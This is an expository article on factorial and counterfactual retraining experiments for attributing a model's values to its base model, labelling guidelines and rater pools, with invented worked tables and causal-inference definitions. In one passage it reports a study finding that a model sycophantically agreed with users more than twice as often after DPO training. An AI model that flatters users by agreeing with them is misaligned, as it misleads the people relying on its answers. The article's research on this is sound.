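# Factorial and counterfactual retraining experiments for attributing a model's values to its base model, labelling guidelines and raters

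## How base models, guidelines and raters jointly shape a model's values

A factorial retraining experiment trains a language model several times, under different combinations of inputs, and compares the values that the finished models express. The main inputs here are the base model from which training starts, the written guidelines that raters follow when they judge responses, and the raters themselves. Factorial designs, which vary several inputs together instead of one at a time, come from agricultural research. *Causal inference from $2^k$ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (Dasgupta, 2012) describes them as efficient because a single experiment assesses the effects of several factors and their interactions.

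Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI raised the question of where a model's values come from in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human judgements. They wrote that a model's final behaviour depends on the underlying model and its data, the fine-tuning data and the training method. They added that the instructions they wrote had influenced how their roughly 40 contractors judged responses. They left the effect of different instructions on the finished model for further study.

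A developer who finds that a model leans too far toward some value can start from another base model, rewrite the guidelines or recruit other raters. How much each change helps may depend on the other two inputs, and a test that varies only one input at a time cannot detect this dependence.

### The training pipeline

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The resulting pretrained model continues text fluently but has no settled habit of answering questions, though it already has leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked small pretrained models from the Llama and Gemma families to name the greatest thing ever in one word, using many variants of that prompt. Llama ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher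 than Gemma did, and words about love and relationships lower.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. This turns it into an instruction-tuned model, and for InstructGPT it took about 13,000 prompts. The stage also shifts the model's values a good deal. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) put 550 value-laden questions to models at many points during training and had GPT-4o classify each response as supporting, neutral or opposed. When they fine-tuned a purely pretrained Llama-3 model with 3 billion parameters on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and a chatbot, the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly all of it within the first tenth of training. When they instead fine-tuned the same pretrained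 model on the synthetic task instructions of the Alpaca dataset, it became hardly more neutral (0.01) and moved 0.15 toward support. People generally use both datasets to teach instruction-following, so these shifts in views on immigration are a by-product.

In the next stage, a model writes several responses to each prompt, which form the candidate pool, and human raters rank them or pick the better of two. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, most of which came from supervised fine-tuned versions of the same model. Raters work from a guideline text. OpenAI, for example, said in *Introducing the Model Spec* that it intended its public document on model behaviour to serve as guidelines for the researchers and trainers who work with human feedback. Because such texts change, "guideline version" here means one particular text, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec*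 (2025), dated 27 October. A "rater pool" is the defined population from which a developer recruits raters, as distinct from the individuals who end up doing the work. The prompts, the responses and the raters' choices together make up a preference dataset.

Preference training then uses that dataset to change the model, and there are two common ways to do it. The older one starts with a reward model, which learns to give each response a score $r$. It usually assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$ depends only on the difference in scores:

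$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), next adjusts the language model so that its responses score well, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO raises the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one, using the starting model's probabilities as the baseline.

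Both methods aim at the same ideal result, for which Rafailov and colleagues give a formula:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's probability for a response, $\pi$ is the trained model's probability, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In this idealised form, preference training multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. The starting model therefore still influences the trained model however good the preference data are, though its influence shrinks as the penalty weakens. A starting model can also have an influence through the reward model, because developers usually build that from a language model too. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and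 settings. The two reward models ranked value words differently, and the gap narrowed over training on some 77,000 preferences but did not close.

Here, "base model" means the model from which preference training starts. Many papers use the term only for a purely pretrained model, so it helps to check what each one means by it. If two base models are already instruction-tuned, swapping one for the other may change both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning examples, and the WildChat and Alpaca results suggest that changing the fine-tuning examples alone can have a large effect.

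Current pipelines follow the same order with additions. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports on an openly documented model family whose training runs from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning to a further round of reinforcement learning. Some current pipelines rely much less on human raters. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs were labelled without a judge, by counting the response from a 32-billion-parameter model as better than the one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4.1 judged another part of the data. An experiment on such a pipeline can still vary the judge, but a developer would learn from it about judging models or selection rules, and only by analogy about people.

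How much the preference stage changes values is not settled. Bhatia and colleagues found small shifts with two popular preference datasets, which they traced to the preferred and rejected responses differing mostly in style and length while taking much the same stance. But the study of Olmo 3's pairs found that a 7-billion-parameter model sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after DPO. A null result for guidelines or raters may therefore mean only that the candidate responses differed little in the values they expressed.

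### Factors, cells and effects

A factor is an input that the experimenter deliberately varies, and its levels are the settings it can take. Here the factors are base model, guideline version and rater pool, and a cell is a combination of one level from each. The value score measures the value under study in a trained model's behaviour, for example as the share of test questions on which the model supports immigration.

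Counterfactual retraining means training a model again with one or more inputs changed and the rest of the procedure kept the same. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) varied two inputs, the pretrained model and the instruction dataset. They took two purely pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own instruction dataset and on the other's. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, because two runs with identical inputs can still produce somewhat different models.

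"The rest of the procedure" includes the algorithm. Bhatia and colleagues built synthetic preference pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it, then trained the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on them in several ways. When the supporting responses were marked as preferred, PPO did not change the model's support for immigration, while DPO raised it by 0.53. An experiment that changed both the rater pool and the algorithm between two runs could not show which had caused a difference in the model's values.

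The definitions of effects here follow *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (Zhao and Ding, 2021). A conditional effect is the change in value score from switching one factor while the others stay at stated levels. A main effect is the average of a factor's conditional effects over the combinations of the other factors, usually with equal weights. An interaction is the amount by which one factor's effect changes when another factor is switched. If there is no interaction, all of a factor's conditional effects are equal, so the effect of the raters, for example, can be reported without specifying the base model or guidelines.

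### An invented example

The following numbers are invented and omit random variation between training runs. The value score is the percentage of test prompts on which a model's response favours personal choice over family duty. Base models A and B are both instruction-tuned but have different pretraining. Guideline 1 lets raters decide which to favour. Guideline 2 gives them a rule, such as favouring personal choice on questions about careers and family duty on questions about care for ageing parents. Rater pools X and Y are the adult populations of two countries.

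| Base model and guideline | Rater pool X | Rater pool Y |
|---|---|---|
| A, guideline 1 | 20 | 24 |
| A, guideline 2 | 30 | 30 |
| B, guideline 1 | 40 | 56 |
| B, guideline 2 | 40 | 46 |

Three characters name a cell, so A1X is base model A with guideline 1 and pool X. Let A1X, at 20 percent, be the reference combination, the cell from which changes are counted. Three single switches are possible from there:

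- Base model A to B (B1X): 40 − 20 = 20 points
- Guideline 1 to 2 (A2X): 30 − 20 = 10 points
- Rater pool X to Y (A1Y): 24 − 20 = 4 points

These add up to 34, so a developer who had trained only these four models might well predict a score of 54 for B2Y, the model with all three inputs switched. B2Y's score in the table is 46, a rise of 26. The eight-point difference between the predicted and actual scores is not due to measurement error.

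Switching the base model first raises the score from 20 to 40. Switching the guideline next adds nothing (B1X and B2X both score 40), although the same switch added 10 points with base model A. Switching the pool last adds 6 points, compared with 4 when it was switched from the starting configuration. A different order would give different step sizes but the same 26-point total, so dividing that total among the three factors requires a convention, such as the Shapley value, which averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders.

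The interaction between base model and rater pool, with guideline 1 in force, comes from four cells:

$$\text{B1Y} - \text{B1X} - \text{A1Y} + \text{A1X} = 56 - 40 - 24 + 20 = 12.$$

Moving from base model A to B raises the score by 20 points when pool X does the rating and by 32 points when pool Y does, a difference of 12. Moving from pool X to pool Y raises it by 4 points with base model A and by 16 with base model B, also a difference of 12. Those 12 points appear only when both inputs change, so crediting them to the raters alone or the base model alone would be arbitrary.

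In this table, switching from raters X to raters Y changes the score by 4, 16, 0 or 6 points, depending on the base model and the guideline. The rule raises the score by 10 points with base model A and raters X (A1X to A2X), but lowers it by 10 with base model B and raters Y (B1Y to B2Y). An experiment run in only one of these settings would support a confident but wrong general claim about how much the raters or the guideline matter.

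### Where interactions come from

One ordinary cause of such interactions is a rule that leaves raters less discretion. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) define discretion as the latitude raters have in deciding which response is better, and they found a great deal of it in two widely used safety datasets. If a rule settles a case, two pools of raters who follow it should choose the same response whatever their own views, and in the invented table the pools do differ less under guideline 2 than under guideline 1. But this requires raters to apply the rule. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), a commentary on that work, notes that annotators disagreed even where all the relevant principles pointed to the same response.

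A second cause is that the base model often writes the responses that raters judge. If base model A hardly ever produces a response that defends personal choice, raters from pool Y rarely can reward one, even if they strongly prefer such responses, so replacing pool X with pool Y changes little.

The third is arithmetic. Percentages can't go below 0 or above 100, so the same change in odds shifts a model's percentage less when it starts near either limit. If preference training triples the odds that a model sides with personal choice, a model that starts at 50 percent rises to 75, while one that starts at 90 percent rises only to about 96.

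Real training also shows some sign of depending on the starting point. When Bhatia and colleagues reversed the labels on their synthetic pairs, so that the opposing responses counted as preferred, DPO moved the model only partway and opposition did not become its dominant stance. They attribute this to the training objective, which keeps the new model close to the old one. Because the pairs were synthetic and no human raters took part, the result gives reason to expect interactions between base models and raters but does not estimate their size.

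## Which causal questions retraining can answer

Asking how much the raters or the base model matter can mean several things. A developer may want to know how one released model would behave if different people had rated its training data, or how changing the raters usually affects all the models the company trains. Someone comparing base models may want to know the whole effect of replacing one with another, or only the part that remains when both are trained on the same responses. Each question can be stated exactly as a difference between two models' scores, and usually at least one of those models still has to be trained.

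### A potential outcome for every cell

A potential outcome is the result that would follow if a unit, such as a patient or a plot of land, received a particular treatment, whether or not it does. Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin extend this idea to factorial experiments by giving each unit one potential outcome for each combination of factor levels, so three two-level factors give eight. Here $V(b,g,r)$ is the value score of the model that results from base model $b$, guideline version $g$ and rater pool $r$. In the invented table, $V(A,1,X)$ is 20 and $V(B,2,Y)$ is 46.

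A patient cannot both take a drug and go without it, so researchers see only one of that patient's potential outcomes and have to compare groups instead. Retraining avoids much of this problem because a developer can train a copy of base model A in every cell, with the same prompts and random seed. Raters are harder to reuse because those who have worked under guideline 1 remember it when they are given guideline 2, so each cell needs new raters from the same pool. $V(b,g,r)$ is therefore best read as an average over the seeds and raters that a developer might have drawn.

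The framework makes two assumptions. The first is that the outcome for one unit does not depend on the treatment of the others, which would be false if, for example, the model from one cell wrote training responses for another. The second is that each treatment comes in a single version, which is hard to meet when the treatment is "base model B" or "raters from pool Y".

### One model or many

Suppose the developer ships B1X, which scores 40. To find out what this model would be like if pool Y had done the rating, the developer needs the conditional effect at the shipped cell:

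$$V(B,1,Y) - V(B,1,X) = 56 - 40 = 16.$$

One of the two models already exists, so comparing them takes only one new training run, ignoring random variation between runs. The comparison doesn't involve base model A or guideline 2.

The pool's main effect is a different quantity, and it needs a stated set of base models and guidelines, with a weight $w_{bg}$ for each combination:

$$\sum_{b,g} w_{bg}\,\big[V(b,g,Y) - V(b,g,X)\big].$$

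With equal weights on all four combinations, the average effect is (4 + 0 + 16 + 6) / 4 = 6.5 points, though no single model in the table moves by that amount. A company that has given up guideline 1 but still uses both base models should average only the 0 and the 6, which gives 3 points. None of these numbers is more correct than the others, but a report that "raters matter by 6.5 points" is incomplete unless it also states which combinations were averaged and with what weights.

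The average over test prompts can hide something as well. A rise from 40 to 56 percent might come from a slightly greater tendency to favour personal choice on every prompt, or from a complete reversal on 16 prompts in a hundred. Dasgupta and colleagues note that once each unit has its own potential outcomes, researchers can study the median or the spread of the individual effects as well as their mean. With each prompt as a unit, that would separate the two cases. (Their formula for an interaction also divides by two, so the 12-point interaction between base model and pool under guideline 1 would appear as 6 in their notation.)

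With guideline 1 and pool X, the effect of switching from base model A to base model B is $V(B,1,X) - V(A,1,X)$, or 20 points. This is a total effect, so it includes everything that follows from the switch, including any effect of base model B writing different responses for the raters to judge.

### The path through the rated responses

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow means that one thing directly affects another. In an ordinary pipeline, arrows run from the base model to the candidate pool, then to the raters' labels, and then to the trained model. The guideline version and the rater pool each have an arrow into the labels. The base model also has an arrow straight to the trained model, and often another path through the reward model. The candidate pool also has an arrow straight to the trained model, because a method such as DPO trains on the text of the responses as well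 as the choice between them.

In a single round of rating, the raters don't influence the responses, so comparing two pools of raters on responses written by the base model in use captures the whole effect of switching pools. Comparing them on responses from another source measures a different quantity, which may be larger or smaller. If the developer collects ratings in several rounds, the first round changes the model that writes the responses for the second, so the raters then influence the responses too.

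For the base model, the candidate pool is a mediator, meaning a variable that the cause affects and that in turn affects the outcome. A controlled direct effect is the effect of the base model when the experimenter sets the candidate pool to the same fixed content in both runs. With guideline 1 and pool Y in force throughout, and $c$ for the candidate pool, it is

$$\text{CDE}(c) = V(B,c) - V(A,c).$$

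Christian and colleagues' comparison of Llama and Gemma reward models has this form, but its outcome was a ranking of words rather than the behaviour of a finished chatbot.

The table below extends the invented example. Raters from pool Y label three sets of responses under guideline 1, and the developer trains both base models on each set. The third set is an existing collection that neither A nor B generated.

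| Base model | A's responses | B's responses | Off-the-shelf responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 34 | 30 |
| B | 36 | 56 | 35 |

The total effect of the base model is the difference between the two models when each is trained on its own responses, which is 56 − 24 = 32 points. The controlled direct effect is 12 points with A's responses, 22 with B's and 5 with the off-the-shelf set. An experimenter who reports a direct effect of 5 points therefore has to say which responses were used.

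It is tempting to define the effect that passes through the responses in the same way, by holding something else fixed. But as *Direct and indirect effects* points out, no set of variables can be held constant so that the direct path closes while the indirect one stays open. The alternative is to keep the base model and change only the responses. An interventional indirect effect compares training one base model on responses drawn at random from what B would write with training the same base model on responses drawn from what A would write:

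$$\text{IIE}(b) = E\big[V(b,C_B)\big] - E\big[V(b,C_A)\big],$$

where $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the random draws and $E$ denotes the average over them. In the table this comes to 34 − 24 = 10 points for base model A and 56 − 36 = 20 points for base model B.

The label "interventional" means that someone could carry out the comparison. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a 2024 guide for applied researchers, contrasts such effects with "natural" direct and indirect effects, which no experiment can test. A natural effect is defined using the value the mediator would have taken for the same individual under the other treatment, which nobody can find out for a patient. The two kinds are closer for language models, because a developer can save A's responses and train B on them. The guide also warns that interventional direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. They do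 in the table (12 + 20 = 32), but only because the example leaves out chance variation in what each base model writes.

### Why subtraction can mislead

An easier way to estimate an indirect effect is to subtract the direct effect from the total effect. VanderWeele (2016) describes a version of this in regression analysis, where researchers estimate the effect with and without the mediator in the model and sometimes interpret the difference as the indirect effect. This interpretation assumes, among other things, that the cause and the mediator do not interact.

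In the invented example, subtracting the controlled direct effect for A's responses gives 32 − 12 = 20 points. This is the indirect effect for base model B, because A's responses are the ones A would have used anyway. Subtracting the controlled direct effect for the off-the-shelf set gives 32 − 5 = 27 points, which is more than a change of responses produces with either base model.

A decomposition that VanderWeele proposed shows where the excess comes from. With the formulas in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, the 32 points divide as follows:

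- 5 points from switching the base model on off-the-shelf responses, the controlled direct effect.
- 7 points because the same switch has a larger effect on A's responses than on the off-the-shelf set (12 − 5).
- 10 points because its effect grows again when B's responses replace A's (22 − 12).
- 10 points from giving base model A the responses of B (34 − 24).

Subtraction lumps the last three together. But the 7 points do not pass through the responses, since they compare A's responses with a set that neither model wrote. If B wrote exactly the same responses as A, the total effect of the base model would be 36 − 24 = 12 points, and the controlled direct effect on the off-the-shelf set would still be 5. Subtraction would then give an indirect effect of 7 points when the true indirect effect is zero.

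Without interaction, the controlled direct effect would be the same for every set of responses and the problem would disappear. With interaction, the 27 points still have a practical use. They measure how much of the gap between the two base models would vanish if the developer trained both on the off-the-shelf responses, though not how much of the gap the models' own responses had caused. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states that the remainder no longer has a meaningful causal interpretation when there is interaction, which seems too strong given this use.

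### What changes when the base model changes

These definitions assume that it is clear what switching a factor involves. Switching the base model means replacing one file of weights with another, which also changes the pretraining corpus, the architecture, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model processes) and often the instruction tuning. Itzhak and colleagues' two pretrained models, for example, differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining data. This causes no problem when choosing which of two files to start from, because each file is a single version of the treatment. But comparing the files cannot isolate the effect of a pretraining corpus on a model's values, because each file is one of many models that could have been built from its corpus, and any of the differences between the files could have affected the result.

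Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, describes a similar gap in agricultural research. Researchers can observe that a trait differs between crop varieties and locations, but it is hard to identify the measurable genetic and environmental factors behind the difference. "Llama" and "Gemma", like the names of crop varieties, don't identify the underlying factors. Isolating the effect of the corpus would require two pretraining runs that were alike in everything else, which few groups can afford. The effect of instruction tuning is easier to isolate, as when Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained Llama on two different datasets.

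### Rater pools, identity and guidelines

A developer can assign work to rater pools at random, for instance by tossing a coin for each prompt to decide whether pool X or pool Y judges its responses. This prevents systematic differences between the prompts each pool sees, but not between the raters themselves. Raters in two countries may differ in language, education, annotation experience and the pay they accept, as well as in moral outlook, and a developer cannot randomly assign nationality. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of all the differences that come with recruiting from Y instead of X.

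It is harder to say whether a rater's nationality is itself a cause. A potential outcome needs some account of what it would mean to set the factor to another level, and it is unclear what "the same rater, but from the other country" would be. Epidemiologists nevertheless study country of birth as an exposure. *Adjusting for outcome risk factors in immigrant datasets* explains that comparisons of immigrants and non-immigrants often aim at the total effect, without separating the paths by which country of birth might affect health. Adjusting for a risk factor on one of those paths removes that path's contribution from the estimate. Matching raters on education therefore removes part of nationality's effect if growing up in a country affects how much schooling people get. If schooling differs only because of how the platform recruits, matching removes a difference created by recruitment.

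Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, gave an extreme example of what such a total can include. A gene that affects metabolism may affect skin pigment, skin colour may lead to discrimination in hiring, and discrimination leads to lower income. A standard statistical analysis would then show only that economic success is heritable. Similarly, if a platform pays raters in one country so little that they hurry, the effect would show up in an experiment as a difference between national pools, which a careless reader would attribute to culture.

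A developer could also ask a more specific question, such as how much of the gap between pools X and Y would remain if both had the same pay and the same hours of training. A 2023 study of stroke patients, *Mediation Analyses of the Mechanisms by Which Socioeconomic Status, Comorbidity, Stroke Severity, and Acute Care Influence Stroke Outcome*, asked a similar question. It estimated how much of the association between social status and poor outcomes would disappear if patients of low status had the same distribution of other illnesses, or the same access to specialist stroke units, as patients of higher status. Unlike the stroke researchers, the developer could equalise the pools' pay and training hours and then retrain the model. Any remaining gap would be the part that equal pay and training had failed to remove, not the effect of nationality alone.

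A guideline version raises a different difficulty because it affects the model only through the people who read it, so $V(b,g,r)$ is undefined until $r$ is specified. With base model B, the switch to guideline 2 changes nothing under pool X and lowers the score by 10 points under pool Y. Calling either result "the effect of guideline 2" would suggest that it belongs to the document alone. A guideline switch can also combine several changes. Companies may introduce a new text together with new worked examples and another round of rater training, and an experiment that changes all of these at once measures only their combined effect. Even a change of text alone usually involves many passages, and the comparison does not show which of them moved the score.

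### Lewontin's argument against shares

None of these contrasts provides the kind of figure people often want, such as "70 percent of this model's values come from the base model". Lewontin argued that when causes interact, no such number exists for an individual result. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks would be absurd. A trained model resembles the second wall because the ratings have an effect only by changing a base model.

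Scientists had tried to avoid the problem by dividing up variation instead. The analysis of variance, or ANOVA, takes a population of results and asks how much of their spread goes with each factor. Applied to base models and rater pools, it writes the deviation of a score from the overall mean $\mu$ as

$$V - \mu = (\bar V_b - \mu) + (\bar V_r - \mu) + I_{br} + e,$$

where $\bar V_b$ is the average score of models with the same base model, $\bar V_r$ the average for the same rater pool, $I_{br}$ the interaction and $e$ whatever is left. Lewontin objected that this is true by definition and holds only locally: the averages depend on which combinations happen to be common in the population.

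The four guideline 1 scores in the invented example (20, 24, 40 and 56) illustrate the objection. If all four cells are equally common, base models account for 83 percent of the variance, rater pools for 12 percent and the interaction for 4 percent. If 90 percent of models instead start from B, with the two pools still equally common, the share for base models falls to 51 percent and the share for rater pools rises to 46 percent, even though every potential outcome is the same.

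Holding a factor constant can even increase the variance. If 95 percent of models start from A and the rest from B, the variance of the scores is about 39. If every model starts from B instead, the base model no longer varies, but the variance of the scores rises to 64 because scores under B depend more on who does the rating. Lewontin used this kind of case to argue that a variance component doesn't measure the variance that would remain if one removed the other causes.

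Lewontin's main concern was that people would mistake heritable traits for fixed ones. Even when genetic differences account for all the variation in a trait, a simple change in the environment may alter it completely. Similarly, if a company has used one guideline text for every model, guidelines will explain none of the variation among its models, but a new text might still change them. Lewontin wanted researchers to study the "norm of reaction" instead, a table that gives the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. A table of potential outcomes for cells is the same kind of object. He made one exception to his criticism of ANOVA, for effects that simply add. The differences between genotypes are then the same in every environment, so it doesn't matter which combinations are common.

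### Why specific contrasts survive

In *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, the philosopher Robert Northcott (2008) accepts the criticism of ANOVA but rejects the conclusion that causes of an individual result cannot be compared. He defines the strength of a cause as the difference between the effect with the cause at its actual level and the effect with it at a chosen alternative level, while background conditions stay the same. This is a conditional effect, and it has a definite value once the alternative and the background are specified, even when causes interact.

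A drawback is that we now can't say which cause is more important without specifying the alternatives, even in Lewontin's exceptional case, where the effects add. Northcott imagines such a case, a population of plants with three breeds and three fertilizers, all equally common. ANOVA assigns fertilizer a sum of squares of 5,400 and breed only 150. But raising the share of plants on expensive fertilizer from a third to 40 percent adds 3 units of height, while switching entirely to the tallest breed adds 5. If the farmer's options are instead to put half the plants on expensive fertilizer or to raise the tallest breed's share to two thirds, the fertilizer change adds 7.5 units and the breed change adds 2.5.

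Likewise, whether the base model or the rater pool matters more depends on the alternatives. The answer may be the base model if the alternative is another company's model, but the raters if the only other base model available is last month's version of the same one. Comparing a factor with its complete absence doesn't give a neutral measure either. Northcott points out that a plant with no genes and a plant with no environment would both have a height of zero, so each cause would get credit for the full height. In training, removing the raters still leaves a base model with a value score, but removing the base model leaves no model at all.

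Philosophers still dispute whether causation comes in degrees. Demirtas (2022) argues in *Causation comes in degrees* that it does, but notes that others consider the idea an illusion. A developer choosing between two changes does not have to settle this, because a contrast between two specified models is enough. Northcott observes that a single contrast often needs only two cells of a table, while ANOVA needs all of them.

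## Crossing all three factors, in full or in part

A developer who trains a model for every combination of base model, guidelines and rater pool can later work out any contrast between them, including contrasts nobody planned. With two levels of each factor, this full factorial design takes eight models. Training only some of the eight takes fewer resources but confounds some effects that the full design can separate.

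### Running the full design

The steps are as follows.

1. Choose the levels of each factor, the value score and the training recipe, and write them down before anyone rates anything.
2. Fix one set of prompts for all cells. On many of them, plausible responses should differ in the value under study.
3. Generate the responses. In the invented example each base model writes its own, so raters judge two sets. Sharing one set saves labelling but turns the base model's effect into a controlled direct effect.
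4. Recruit raters from pool X and pool Y by the same procedure, with the same pay and the same screening.
5. Within each pool, assign raters at random to guideline 1 or guideline 2, and let nobody see both. The two groups from pool X are then alike on average, so a systematic difference in their choices comes from the guideline.
6. Build preference datasets of equal size, with the same number of judgements per comparison and one rule for disagreements.
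7. Train each base model on its dataset for every combination of guideline and pool, using the declared recipe throughout.
8. Evaluate all eight models on the same held-out prompts with the same sampling settings. Whoever or whatever scores the answers should not know which cell they came from.

The developer can undo the random assignment in step 5 by excluding raters or pairs in a way that depends on the guideline. Suppose raters take a quiz on their guideline and the developer drops those who fail. If guideline 2 is harder, the raters who remain under it will be more careful as a group than those who remain under guideline 1. Screening everyone before assignment is safer. Discarding ties causes a similar problem. If raters may decline to choose, the guideline that leaves more pairs undecided produces a smaller dataset of easier prompts. Adding other prompts restores the size but not the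 mix of prompts, whereas requiring a choice on every pair preserves both.

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained all eight combinations of a different set of three factors: the instruction-tuned model (Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1), the feedback dataset (one of two), and the algorithm (DPO or PPO). Each model had one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, then one pass of preference training. Even with this common recipe, the dataset seems to play a different role under each algorithm. DPO learns directly from the dataset's choices, but the PPO runs apparently took their scores from an existing reward model, ArmoRM. If so, the dataset could affect those runs only through its prompts and the fine-tuning examples.

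### The same settings or equally good ones

"One declared recipe" can mean using the same hyperparameters (settings, such as learning rate, that a developer chooses before training) or using the same procedure to choose them.

The same training settings can affect two base models differently. A learning rate that suits base model A may barely change base model B, or may damage it, and the measured effect of the base model then includes this mismatch. That comparison is right for a developer who plans to swap the base model in an existing pipeline and leave the settings alone, but wrong for one who would retune the pipeline after the swap.

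Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to a small language model, including a new optimiser (the algorithm that updates the model's weights). After preliminary runs, Sengupta set the peak learning rate at 0.002 for the standard optimiser and 0.016 for the new one. A shared rate of 0.002 would have tested the new optimiser at an eighth of the rate that suited it. Sengupta did not tune each architecture separately, and describes the comparison as one between complete optimiser recipes.

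A reasonable compromise is to give each base model the same tuning budget, say ten trial runs, and use the chosen settings in all four of that model's cells. The criterion for choosing settings could be how well the trained model predicts raters' choices on held-out comparisons. It should not be the value score, because the tuning itself would bias the result. Tuning each cell separately is harder to justify, since a difference between two guidelines could arise because one search happened to find better settings. If the gap between the base models changes a lot between identical and tuned settings, the settings are a factor in their own right, and the report should give both results.

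### When one group of raters agrees more

Guidelines and rater pools change how consistently raters choose, as well as what they choose. Suppose raters from pool X pick the response that favours personal choice in 60 percent of comparisons, and raters from pool Y pick it in 80 percent. Both pools lean the same way. But under the standard preference model, the difference in reward between two responses is the log-odds of the raters' choice, which comes to

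$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41 \quad\text{for pool X and}\quad \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39 \quad\text{for pool Y.}$$

Pool Y's data therefore push the model more than three times as hard in the same direction.

The 60 percent could reflect a real division of opinion in pool X, or a third of that pool's judgements could have matched pool Y's 80 percent while the other two thirds were random clicks, since 80/3 + 2 × 50/3 = 60. A developer choosing which pool to hire may not mind which explanation is right, but anyone who wants to conclude that people in the two countries hold different values needs to know. Guidelines raise the same problem, because a clear rule increases agreement on every topic it covers and so can move the model further even where raters without the rule already leaned that way.

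Majority voting does not make the signal equal across the two pools. If five raters judge each pair and each independently picks the response at their pool's overall rate, the majority picks it in 68 percent of pairs for pool X and 94 percent for pool Y.

Asking some raters to judge the same pair twice helps distinguish inconsistency within a rater from disagreement between raters. A developer can also train extra models on data with matched agreement, since reversing a random third of pool Y's labels lowers its agreement from 80 to 60 percent. If the models from the two pools still differ after agreement is matched across all topics, the pools must favour different things on different topics, and the gap is not just due to one pool choosing more firmly.

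### Main effects and interactions

Once all eight models exist, one formula covers every effect. Give each factor a sign, −1 for A, guideline 1 and pool X, and +1 for B, guideline 2 and pool Y. In the notation of Chen (2026), in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*, which follows Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin, an effect $k$ in a design with three factors is

$$\tau(k) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{z} g_k(z)\,V(z),$$

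where the sum runs over the eight cells $z$. For a main effect, $g_k(z)$ is the factor's sign in that cell. For an interaction it is the product of the signs of the factors involved. A main effect is then just the average of four scores minus the average of the other four:

- Base model: (40 + 56 + 40 + 46)/4 − (20 + 24 + 30 + 30)/4 = 45.5 − 26 = 19.5
- Guideline: (30 + 30 + 40 + 46)/4 − (20 + 24 + 40 + 56)/4 = 36.5 − 35 = 1.5
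- Rater pool: (24 + 30 + 56 + 46)/4 − (20 + 30 + 40 + 40)/4 = 39 − 32.5 = 6.5

The guideline's four conditional effects are +10 (base model A, pool X), +6 (A, pool Y), 0 (B, pool X) and −10 (B, pool Y). Its main effect is small because a rise in some models cancels a fall in others. A developer who saw only the three numbers above might drop the guideline from further study.

The interactions show where this comes from. Each one takes two values, depending on the level of the remaining factor:

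| Interaction | At the first level of the remaining factor | At its second level | Average | Formula value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and guideline | −10 (pool X) | −16 (pool Y) | −13 | −6.5 |
| Base model and rater pool | 12 (guideline 1) | 6 (guideline 2) | 9 | 4.5 |
| Guideline and rater pool | −4 (base model A) | −10 (base model B) | −7 | −3.5 |

On average, guideline 2 raises the score of models built from A by 8 points and lowers the score of models built from B by 5, which gives the −13. The formula's values are half as large because they measure how far an effect moves from its average. For example, the base model's effect averages 15 points with pool X and 24 with pool Y. Both are 4.5 points from the overall average of 19.5, so the formula gives 4.5. Readers need to know which convention a published table uses. Sengupta points out that an interaction reported as 0.012 means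 that turning on one change alters the benefit of another by about 0.024.

There is also a three-way interaction. The interaction between base model and pool falls from 12 to 6 when guideline 2 replaces guideline 1. This change of −6 corresponds to −1.5 in the formula.

### Training half of the cells

A fractional factorial design runs a chosen subset of the cells. Suppose the developer can afford four models and trains B1X, A2X, A1Y and B2Y. The selection is balanced, since each level appears twice and every pair of levels from two different factors appears once. Taking differences between averages as before gives

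- Base model: (40 + 46)/2 − (30 + 24)/2 = 16
- Guideline: (30 + 46)/2 − (40 + 24)/2 = 6
- Rater pool: (24 + 46)/2 − (40 + 30)/2 = 0

The guideline now looks four times as important as it is on average, and the choice of raters appears to have no effect. The example has no random variation, so the errors come entirely from the choice of cells.

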